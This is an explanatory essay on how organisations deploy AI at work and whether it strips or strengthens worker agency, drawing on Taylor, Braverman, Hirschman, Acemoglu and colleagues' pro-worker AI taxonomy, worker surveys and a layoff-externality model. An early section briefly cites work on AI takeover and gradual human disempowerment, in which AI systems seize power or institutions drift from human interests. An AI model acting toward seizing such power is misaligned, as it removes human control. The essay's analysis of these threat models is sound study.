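# AI at work and human agency: how organisations choose between cutting labour costs and strengthening workers

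## What agency at work is and how an organisation can take it away

Worker agency is a person's power to make and carry out decisions about their work, and to influence or leave the terms on which they do it. Employers have always shaped that power through job design, supervision and pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives them a new way to do so, because current systems can draft, classify, recommend and schedule, and some can carry out long sequences of work that until recently needed a person. An organisation that adopts such a system must still decide what the system does, who acts on its output, and what happens to the labour it saves. Together these decisions are its deployment choice, which can by itself take away people's control over their work. *Stop 'techwashing' layoffs* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that although AI now handles many of the simple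 tasks that firms used to give to new staff, abolishing junior posts is a strategic choice that the technology does not force on them.

### The parts of worker agency

The most visible part of agency is workers' control over what to do next, how to do it and when to depart from the procedure. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to workplaces that use AI. A worker can easily have one kind of authority without the other. For example, an insurance clerk who must sign every refusal but has only one minute to read each file has formal authority but very little real authority.

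Skill matters as much, because permission to overrule a machine is little use to someone who cannot tell when it is wrong. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper by researchers and officials, most of them in Singapore, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue that human review achieves little unless reviewers understand the work, can see the relevant information, and have both enough time and the power to contest what the system produces. They want organisations to assess how much control people can exercise in practice, rather than how much their job descriptions give them. They also point out that people acquire this capability unevenly. Among young workers in Singapore, 74% of degree holders used new technology at work, compared with 38% of those with secondary qualifications.

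The remaining part of agency is bargaining power over the terms of the job. The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes exit, or quitting the organisation, from voice, or pressing for change from within. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), a later dictionary entry, notes that people can use both. Voice is usually harder because it takes time, can invite reprisals and often works only when many people speak together. Workers can resign without anyone's agreement, but they need another job to go to. Exit and voice are both most effective when workers' departure would hurt the employer, because that is when it has most reason to listen.

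A worker can have one part of agency without the others. A courier, for example, may be free to quit but have no say over their route.

### Losing control to a machine and losing it to a manager

Discussions of AI and control often merge two claims. The first concerns the machine and its user: an AI system acts in ways that people cannot correct, or a person defers to its output too readily. Cases range from an office worker who accepts every suggestion on the screen to AI takeover, which Bales describes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans.

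The other claim is that managers build workflows around AI that leave people with less say than they had. This can happen even when the system works as its developers intended and its users are alert and sceptical, because the rules put the decision somewhere else. Neither a more reliable model nor a course in critical thinking removes a rule that forbids staff to depart from the model's answer. Merging the claims also leads people to misdiagnose problems. If a manager allows twenty seconds per check, staff will approve nearly everything, and an observer who sees only the approvals will blame them for trusting the machine too much.

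A call centre might give all its operators the same assistant, a program that follows each call, proposes an answer and suggests a refund. Under one set of rules, operators may use, edit or ignore the proposals, and they decide refunds themselves up to a limit. The centre spends the time saved on difficult calls and training, and staff representatives meet managers every month to review the assistant's mistakes. Under a stricter set of rules, operators must read out the proposed answer, a log records every departure from it, and the suggested refund is final. Operators still face the customer's anger and receive the poor rating. The centre cuts training to two days, since recruits only have to follow the screen, and it does not replace people who leave.

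The software is the same in both arrangements. An operator who moved from the looser rules to the stricter ones would immediately have fewer decisions to make, would lose skill over some months, and would eventually lose any leverage over pay and hours. Wooldridge, in *How AI will indulge bosses’ most toxic instincts*, a newspaper column from late 2025, calls this choice of rules the most important question companies face in deploying AI, and suspects that most will use the technology to strengthen senior managers. That is a hunch, and the evidence on what firms do is more mixed than he allows.

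### How decisions and skill leave the worker

The operator's losses match the three ways an organisation can reduce agency: decisions move away from the worker, the worker's skill decays or loses its value, and the worker becomes dispensable. Employers were taking decisions away from workers and reducing the value of their skills long before AI.

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor made it a principle of management to take decisions away from workers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, first published in 1911, Taylor (1919) argued that management must take over all the planning a workman used to do from experience, because planning and carrying out work required different types of man. His best-known case is a gang that loaded pig iron at Bethlehem. A man with a watch told one labourer when to lift, walk and rest. The labourer's daily load rose from about 12½ tons to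 47½, and his pay from $1.15 to $1.85. By Taylor's account, only about one man in eight in the gang was physically capable of the new pace.

Skilled machining was harder to reduce to instructions. A machinist at a lathe chose among combinations of twelve variables, such as the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and Taylor's experiments on them lasted twenty-six years and included at least 30,000 tests. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and his machinists then had to follow it instead of their own judgement. The employer in the stricter call centre likewise gathers know-how, stores it in an instrument, and makes following that instrument the job.

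The Marxist writer Harry Braverman thought these cases showed the purpose of modern management. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he called the principle behind them the separation of conception from execution. He argued that it secured management's control and made labour cheaper, because workers needed less training and produced more. This deskilling thesis predicts that knowledge will collect in planning offices while most workers become increasingly interchangeable. Taylor had said that under his system labourers rose to do machinists' work and machinists rose to be foremen. Braverman replied that such promotions belong to periods of rapid growth and mask a long decline in skill.

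Later critics objected that control is only a means to profit, and that employers can sometimes earn more by giving workers autonomy and new skills. The critics have the better case. Control requires planning departments and supervisors, which cost money. If autonomy can be profitable, then deskilling is a strategy that some employers choose under some conditions, and Braverman was wrong to treat it as inevitable for all work under capitalism.

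AI brings both routes into office and professional work. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of designers who plan how people use software, found that talk of efficiency concealed changes in who does what, who decides and whose contributions count. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted to an AI system.

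Skills decay when people stop practising them, and they lose market value when a machine supplies the same thing cheaply. A translator, for example, may be as fluent as ever and earn less. Wu and colleagues identify a delayed form of decay. Firms can most easily delegate to AI the tasks that are frequent, procedural and simple to verify, but junior workers develop the judgement they will later need to catch the AI's failures by doing these same tasks. A workflow can therefore have sound oversight at first and lose it years later, even if no procedure changes, because the people who take over the reviewing never learned the work.

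### When an institution no longer needs people

Dispensability is the most disputed route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory for whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they damage themselves if they neglect people. In the United States, payments to labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has pushed even autocracies towards mass schooling.

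If AI systems replace people in most of these roles, the dependence disappears. Explicit steering then weakens too, because a strike cannot stop anything if nobody needs the strikers' work. Elections may continue but decide less. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue or similar income and so has less need to heed its citizens than a state that must tax them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even when each AI system follows its instructions.

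Workers in a single firm can lose agency even if AI doesn't replace all human labour. It is enough that their employer can manage without them, or can credibly say so. A union bargains from a weaker position once an AI alternative exists, even if the firm has not yet installed it. Firms and individuals can also hasten replacement by no longer investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

However, people have influence beyond their labour because they also vote, make laws and own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, argues that if wages vanish, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. It also argues that officials and executives have no evident reason to let go of their formal power as long as AI does what people want, and that a gradual process gives everyone time to notice it and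 respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though organised conflict has often redirected new technology. According to CEPS, for example, skilled artisans went on strike during early mechanisation when they faced replacement by lower-paid women and children, and their protests led to early labour protections.

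Owning capital gives people less security than it seems to. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that people would stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. Property and taxation also depend on state enforcement, so people who lose their wages come to rely on the state's goodwill. Unlike workers who lose their savings, people who live on state transfers have no wages to fall back on if the payments stop.

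The objection is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity ends up powerless, but it offers employees much less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that power may concentrate among a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials, and few people who live on wages belong to those groups. A vote every few years does not decide who approves a refund, unless it leads to a law that applies inside the workplace. The artisans went on strike when production still required a great deal of human labour. Part of the objection still matters for paid work, because statute, collective agreement and ownership can give workers influence that their scarcity no longer gives them. An employer's ability to do without people therefore does not settle how it treats them.

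### Tasks, jobs and workflows

How dispensable AI makes a worker depends on how much of the work it takes over, which everyday language describes loosely. A task is one piece of work with an identifiable result, such as checking an invoice. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat tasks as the building blocks of work. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer assigns to one person. A workflow is the sequence in which people and machines turn tasks into a finished result, including who hands over to whom, who may approve or override, and who steps in when something fails. Wu and colleagues argue for studying workflows because headcount can stay the same while control over decisions shifts, and because time saved on a first draft can be lost to checking it.

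Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better, or do tasks they could not do before, while the person still does part of the work. Some researchers define augmentation more narrowly. Acemoglu and colleagues, who sort technologies into five categories, use "labor-augmenting" only for tools that make workers more effective at what they already do, such as an electric cable stripper. Wu and colleagues call augmentation genuine only if it meets six conditions, including lasting net value, meaningful human control and continued learning.

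An employer can use the same tool to automate a task and augment the job. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for aircraft mechanics that automates the required paperwork. It also augments the job by using the mechanic's photographs, diagnostic data and notes to recommend tests and repair procedures, so that the mechanic can take on rarer and more complex faults. The airline would decide separately whether to use the saved hours for harder repairs or employ fewer mechanics.

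The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He tracked his own working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He suggested that computers should do that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself, and he expected the partnership to last perhaps 10 years, or perhaps 500, before machines outdid the brain at most things. The partnership was meant to replace the arrangement in some large control systems of his day, where engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The operators of those systems, who in his words were "there more to help than to be helped", did whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate.

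## How the same AI tool can replace a worker's skill or extend it

AI could leave an aircraft mechanic, like Licklider's operators, doing by hand whatever the engineers had failed to automate, or it could make the mechanic better at finding faults than any mechanic working alone. Acemoglu and colleagues use this occupation to show how much the outcome depends on the tool's design. In 2024, about 161,000 people in the United States worked as aircraft mechanics and technicians, with median pay of $79,000. The job requires vocational training and federal certification, though people without a certificate can work under a certified mechanic. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy to make maintenance cheaper and more reliable.

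### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors, linked to software that guides the wearer through each inspection and repair. It supposedly makes maintenance easy enough for "any kid with a screwdriver". A person with no certificate can now do the job if they can handle basic tools and follow instructions, because the software decides what to repair. A certified mechanic's training loses most of its market value, since the airline has no reason to pay for knowledge the software provides. Acemoglu and colleagues expect mechanics' pay to fall even if higher productivity leads airlines to hire more of them. In the long term, the developers aim to build a robot that does the manual work as well.

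The AMT Assistant described earlier, named after the authors' abbreviation for the occupation, completes paperwork and recommends tests and repairs. Its user still needs a mechanic's training to weigh the recommendations and decide what to repair. That training becomes more valuable because the mechanic can now handle faults that were previously too difficult. The Assistant also generates practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots, so novices reach an expert standard sooner. Experienced mechanics may be less pleased, because more of their colleagues can now compete for the hardest repairs.

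The Assistant's software doesn't guarantee that mechanics will keep making the decisions. An airline could make the recommendations binding, as the stricter call centre did with its suggested refunds. Its mechanics would then need a certificate to do much the same work that the Automator's user does without one, and managers would eventually question why the airline was paying for it.

AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to inspect and repair spacecraft, first through simulated practice and then with live support in the field. People who already know aircraft are best placed to take the job, although they still need some supervised experience. Their old training gains value because it now leads to a second, growing trade. They decide what to repair, and the software helps them work through problems. Almost nobody maintains spacecraft yet, so they gain without harming other workers. Acemoglu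 and colleagues concede that this will not last, because an improved Liftoff would one day bring in workers who compete with today's trainees.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise earns high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classroom training and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

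The authors sort technologies into five categories by how they change the tasks that people and machines do.

| Category | What changes | Example | Value of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Workers do their existing tasks faster or better | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A machine gets better at what it already does | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
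| Automating | A machine takes over a task from people | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Less expert workers can do a specialist's task | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists |
| New task-creating | People do work that did not exist before | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to plan and install | Rises |

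A better cable stripper can raise or lower an electrician's income, because prices adjust. Suppose an electrician used to wire one room a day for $400 and can now wire two. The electrician will earn $500 a day if competition pushes the price down to $250 a room, but only $300 if it pushes the price down to $150. In the second case, the electrician earns less than before despite doing twice as much work in a day.

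Automation reduces the need for a skill, but how much that harms workers depends on which tasks are automated. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both technologies automate part of writing. Word processors removed typing and retyping, while AI threatens the storytelling that studios pay writers for.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates demand for skills that few people yet have. They credit such technology with most of labour's recovery from earlier waves of automation. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

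However, the word "unambiguously" is too strong. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because most people could learn the work quickly. The authors classify this as more work rather than new work. They also acknowledge that after 1980 automation mainly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more formal education. New tasks can therefore benefit workers as a group without helping the people who lost the old ones.

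Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed employed Americans who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. It found that 27% had seen AI replace some of their tasks and 21% had started doing new ones. The second figure probably overstates task creation as economists define it, which covers only tasks that nobody did before. Coding is a new task for a marketing manager who starts doing it with AI, but programmers already did it, so the tool is levelling expertise by letting a non-programmer do some of their work.

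Users seem to notice the difference between doing more and doing the same work faster. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of people who use Claude, the company's AI model. Respondents in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, most often because they had taken on new tasks. Those whose work had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs.

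### Why a novice's gain can be an expert's loss

Suppose an airline has ten senior mechanics who can trace intermittent electrical faults and forty juniors who cannot. If a senior mechanic leaves, aircraft sit on the ground, so the airline pays well to keep all ten. It then installs the AMT Assistant, and twenty of the juniors learn to trace most of the same faults. The seniors are as good as before, but the airline now has thirty people who can do the work and can manage if one leaves. The juniors can ask for more money at the next pay round, while the seniors have less to bargain with because their threat to leave, which Hirschman calls "exit", is much weaker.

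The airline could protect the senior mechanics by moving them on to faults that the juniors still cannot handle even with the Assistant, as doctors can concentrate on complex cases when technicians take over routine measurements. Cheaper repairs could also protect the senior mechanics by increasing the amount of repair work that airlines want, but the airline does not directly control that demand.

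Ride-hailing apps such as Uber made taxi drivers' knowledge of a city's streets unnecessary and let people drive passengers without a taxi licence. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both changes.

### Gans's objection

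In a newsletter response to the paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and doubted that anyone else did. He sees a paradox in defining it as technology that both expands what workers can do and makes their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and expanding what workers can do makes it less scarce. Mass schooling had the same effect on literacy. People who could read and write lost the large advantage they had when few others could, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers.

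Ride-hailing is a good test of the objection because it raised output and cut some wages. Existing drivers were worse off, while new drivers gained work and passengers gained cheaper and more convenient rides. The number of drivers grew by 60%, so their total earnings, relative to average pay in the economy, rose unless the average driver's relative earnings fell by more than 37.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that new drivers now vastly outnumber the old ones, but still decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it turned drivers' expertise into a commodity. Their label is therefore based on the price of a skill, which is a poor guide to whether workers in general benefited.

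The paradox is less damaging than Gans suggests. When a task is new, as with Liftoff, people can become more capable while the skill stays scarce, until enough of them have learned it. His comparison with education also overlooks whether workers keep the skill. Someone who learns to read can take that ability to any employer, whereas a technician who depends on the Automator loses the ability without the hard hat and has no more bargaining power than anyone else who can wear one. A tool that narrows the gap between workers by teaching them gives them agency in a way that one that tells them what to do does not, but only experiments can show which of the two a given tool does.

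Gans makes a stronger point when he says that economists cannot reliably predict what a technology will do to wages. One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples supports him. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, built an assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faulty machinery and reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues count it as pro-worker, but they concede that they have no data on wages and that it could increase competition among technicians. Gans would rather start from a market failure, such as pollution, where firms do not pay some of the costs they create. The paper names several market failures, but he finds it hard to connect them to the tools it promotes.

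"Pro-worker" is therefore a weak basis for certifying a product or awarding a subsidy. The distinction between replacing a worker's skill and extending it is still useful inside a workplace, because long before wages change, anyone can see whether a tool requires a trained person and leaves the decision to that person.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, approached the question from the side of the task, asking how much human involvement it needs. They were studying AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps of work using software tools. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

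- H1: the AI agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent cannot complete the task without human input.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues associate levels H1 and H2 with automation and levels H3 to H5 with augmentation. They do not regard a higher level as better, since few people would want to be essential to a tedious task such as transferring data.

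Despite its name, the scale measures how involved a person is in a task, not how much authority they have. The Automator cannot turn a bolt, so it needs a person throughout the repair, which would put the job at H4 or H5. Yet the worker wearing the hard hat decides nothing. A high rating shows that the employer still needs somebody, but what that person may decide depends on the workplace's rules.

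### What workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first talked about their work in a recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 AI experts judged what AI agents could do at the time.

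Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, giving them an average rating above 3. Few tasks drew strong average ratings either way, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating just 17.1% of tasks. Workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task most often said they wanted to free up time for high-value work, a reason they gave in 69% of cases.

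Equal partnership (H3) was the most wanted level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The gap was two levels on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The researchers read this as a desire for more agency, but workers were rating how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker who chose H4 might have wanted to keep control or might have doubted that the software was good enough, and the answers don't show which.

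In a later study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers whether particular tasks felt pointless, unnecessary or done only for appearances. The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted to automate it, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

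Employers who automate whatever is technically easiest may not start with those tasks. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same 202 workers in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* and found that the tasks most exposed to AI tended to be the ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. They measured exposure from patents, which show what inventors are working on but only indirectly what firms install.

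### Four zones, and what has changed since

Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings to sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that workers want to hand over and AI can do are in the "green light" zone. Those that AI can do but workers want to keep are in the "red light" zone, where the researchers advise caution. Tasks that workers want to hand over but AI cannot yet do are an "R&D opportunity", and tasks that workers want to keep and AI cannot yet do are "low priority".

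The researchers then used a language model to match these tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, based on the companies' own descriptions. Of the matches, 41.0% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, the two in which workers' desire for automation was low. But the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones, so the start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than set out to defy them.

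The capability ratings date from early 2025, and AI has since surpassed them. The experts placed only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, mainly at H5, and that judgement no longer holds for mathematics. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's progress on office work, using test assignments based on duties that workers in the Stanford survey most wanted to delegate, such as checking a reporter's facts against conflicting public records. Claude Opus 4, a model from spring 2025, scored 21.9% on the harder set. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% about a year later, and stronger models have followed. The scoring is strict, since an agent earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step is right.

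As AI becomes more capable, tasks that workers want automated move from the R&D zone to the green-light zone, and tasks they want to keep move from the low-priority zone to the red-light zone. Whether workers keep these tasks therefore depends increasingly on their employer's decisions, because the software's limits no longer prevent automation.

Workers' preferences may have shifted too, and the Stanford group's website lists no second round of the survey. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) provide the closest substitute in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 American adults with experience of AI almost the same question about tasks in nine areas of life. In the workplace scenarios, only 11.1% wanted AI to do the entire task. The average answer, converted to the Stanford scale, was 2.96, just below the midpoint. That suggests no great change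 since 2025, although the sample was small and not limited to workers.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people will often let AI carry out a task if they keep the final say, but the evidence for that condition is weak. Across all nine areas, 48% of the written answers asked AI to carry out the task itself, and only 8.8% explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, which would be unwise in a workplace where the employer sets the rules.

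People in broader samples are warier. In a 2026 Anthropic survey reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a majority of Americans wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs on most tasks. Nearly half refused it even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, such as research and data analysis. Yet *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 66% of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. People can be willing to use AI at work and still want it kept out of particular parts of their job.

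Workers' expectations of AI are much bleaker than their wishes. In a survey for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), two-thirds of American workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, rather than better by freeing them from repetitive tasks. About half thought the benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% thought most or all would go to workers. The workers in the Stanford survey mostly wanted automation so they could use the time it saved to do better work, but few people seem to expect their employer to let them.

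### Three questions to ask of any deployment

The first thing to establish is who decides, which can be seen from what happens when a worker disagrees with the tool. The worker still makes the decision if they have enough time to form their own judgement and can act on it without penalty.

A practical way to tell whose skill gains value is to compare how long a newcomer needs to learn the job with and without the tool. If the time falls from years to days, as with the Automator, existing staff's training is losing value. If newcomers still have to learn the trade and experienced staff move on to work they could not do before, both groups' skills may gain value.

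The final question is where the saved time goes. It can go into harder work, training or shorter hours, or the employer can take it by raising targets and leaving vacancies unfilled. This is usually easier to see in staffing plans and performance targets than in the announcement of the tool.

The US patent office, for example, gave its examiners AI search software that finds related inventions by concept as well as by keyword. MIT Sloan, the business school where Johnson teaches, explains that the software may merely reduce the time examiners spend on each application, or it may allow deeper analysis that makes their judgement more valuable. Examiners can spend the saved time on difficult cases only if the office does not raise the number of applications each of them must finish.

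## Why firms use AI to cut labour costs, and what holds them back

A patent office has no competitors, so its managers can choose to let examiners spend saved hours on difficult cases. A company has to weigh that use of the hours against its costs. Suppose an insurer pays $60,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, for each clerk who checks claims. Software could do one clerk's checking for $15,000 a year in fees, plus $10,000 to fit it to the insurer's records and procedures. The insurer would save $35,000 for each clerk it dismissed. If the software wrongly refuses some claims and the insurer loses $20,000 of profit because customers leave, the saving shrinks to $15,000. If it loses $40,000, it would be $5,000 worse off than if it had kept the clerk.

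The insurer could also buy the software, keep the clerk, and have the clerk investigate suspicious claims that nobody had time for. If the $20,000 estimate for lost customers is right, and the clerk prevents that loss by catching wrongful refusals, keeping the clerk is more profitable than dismissal if the investigations are worth more than $40,000 a year. Managers can read the wage and the software fee from their accounts, but they have to guess what better investigations would earn and how many customers would leave. A cautious manager may therefore prefer dismissal even when keeping the clerk would be more profitable.

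### Why full automation can cost more than it saves

The insurer can automate part of a clerk's work and leave the rest to the clerk. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled how much of a task a firm would automate to minimise its costs in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, the firm chooses how accurate its AI system should be, the system does as much of the work as that accuracy allows, and people do the rest. Greater accuracy saves more labour but requires spending more on data and computing. The firm should stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save.

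The model estimates how much labour a given accuracy saves from how much uncertainty the system leaves for a person to resolve. For example, software that narrows an X-ray from dozens of possible diagnoses to three leaves the radiologist much less to decide. Li and colleagues assume that working time falls in proportion to this uncertainty, based on psychological experiments in which people took longer to respond when the outcome was more uncertain.

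They then trained image-recognition models in 80 configurations to estimate how much data and computation greater accuracy requires. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is sound or defective, a small system could replace 80.4% of the human time. A larger one, with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation, raised that to 91.1%. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raised the share from 35.1% to 75.1%, leaving about a quarter of the work to people.

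Li and colleagues combined these costs with American wage data and a survey of people familiar with the jobs, covering 420 tasks that depend on sight. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that make up 10.8% of the pay for this work (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). People would remain cheaper for the rest, mostly because few firms are large enough to recover the cost of development.

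Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not a step towards full automation, but their own figures undercut this. If a single system for each task served the whole economy, full automation would be cheapest for tasks that account for 95.8% of the same pay. They treat this case as an upper limit, but a firm that rents a general model and pays by use is already closer to it than a firm that builds its own. The high cost of accuracy therefore protects workers mainly in unusual or complicated tasks. When firms in the same industry share systems, software in the model takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation. For zoologists, who may have to tell some 250 species apart, the figure is about 6%, all of it through partial automation.

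Partial automation in this sense also doesn't guarantee augmentation. Saved labour is the only benefit included in the model, and where an industry partly automated a task, the software took over 93.4% of the visual work on average, leaving an employer needing far fewer people for the rest. The estimates cover only image recognition, and the survey dates from late 2023, so they are more useful for showing how the costs work than for predicting how many office jobs AI will replace.

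### Paying people to catch the errors

AI's mistakes hold firms back more when no worker is there to correct them. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces a worker must be almost flawless almost all the time, while a tool that assists one can be useful despite many faults. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis but can't make one. So they expect AI to work better assisting workers than replacing them, although this advantage shrinks as AI becomes reliable at more tasks.

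Until then, somebody has to find the errors. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that people who don't know a subject can't tell generative AI's wrong answers from its right ones. In their theoretical model, a firm's junior staff handle routine problems and pass hard ones to experts. If the firm automates the junior work, it does best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because they must check the output without sending every doubtful case to the experts. If it uses AI to extend what juniors can do, it can hire people who know less.

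The model also gives a reason not to dismiss experts early. As AI improves, the number of juniors per expert first falls and only later rises, because the firm needs experts to handle the cases that AI and junior staff cannot settle. This adds to the insurer's costs beyond the software fee, because a clerk who can recognise a wrongful refusal earns more than one who only applies the rules, and the insurer may still need several such clerks.

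### Why no firm counts all the customers it costs

A dismissed clerk also spends less, which costs other businesses money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms would keep cutting jobs even if they could all see that they were losing customers as a result, because of a demand externality. Most of the spending that a firm's layoffs destroy would have gone to other firms, so the firm doesn't count that loss when deciding whether to cut jobs.

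The model has a sector of identical firms whose tasks each occupy one worker. Every firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, and each automated task costs one job. Four quantities determine the choice:

- *s* is the saving per automated task, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *ℓ* is the demand lost per displaced worker: the income the worker does not recover from a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products.
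- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is the integration friction, which sets how quickly costs rise as the firm moves on to tasks that are harder to automate. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, integrating the next one costs *kα*.

Suppose the wage is $100 and the AI costs $30, so the saving, *s*, is $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income, and so is $70 worse off. Workers spend half of their income in the sector, so the sector's lost spending, *ℓ*, is $35.

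The firms sell the same product at the same price and therefore share the sector's revenue equally. When one of them displaces a worker, the sector loses $35, but that firm's own revenue falls by only $35 divided by *N*. With two firms, that is $17.50. With a hundred, it is 35 cents. Each firm goes on automating until integrating the next task costs as much as it would save, after subtracting the firm's own share of the lost revenue:

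*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

Firms that decided together to maximise their total profit would count the whole $35:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, so it widens as the number of competitors grows. If *k* equals the wage, $100, the formulas give these results:

| | Share of tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Workers' total income, compared with before |
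|---|---|---|---|
| Firms deciding jointly | 35% | +6.1% | 76% |
| Two rivals | 52.5% | +4.6% | 63% |
| Very many rivals | Approaches 70% | Approaches zero | Approaches 51% |

In the most crowded market, firms earn almost no more profit than before any of them automated, while workers lose about half their income.

Foreseeing the loss of customers does not help a firm, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its revenue by the same amount whatever it does. If it keeps its staff, it still loses those customers and also gives up the savings. An agreement to limit automation would fail because every member would gain by breaking it, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces each firm to damage the system they all depend on. This mechanism could produce much of what Braverman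 predicted even if no employer wanted more control over its workers.

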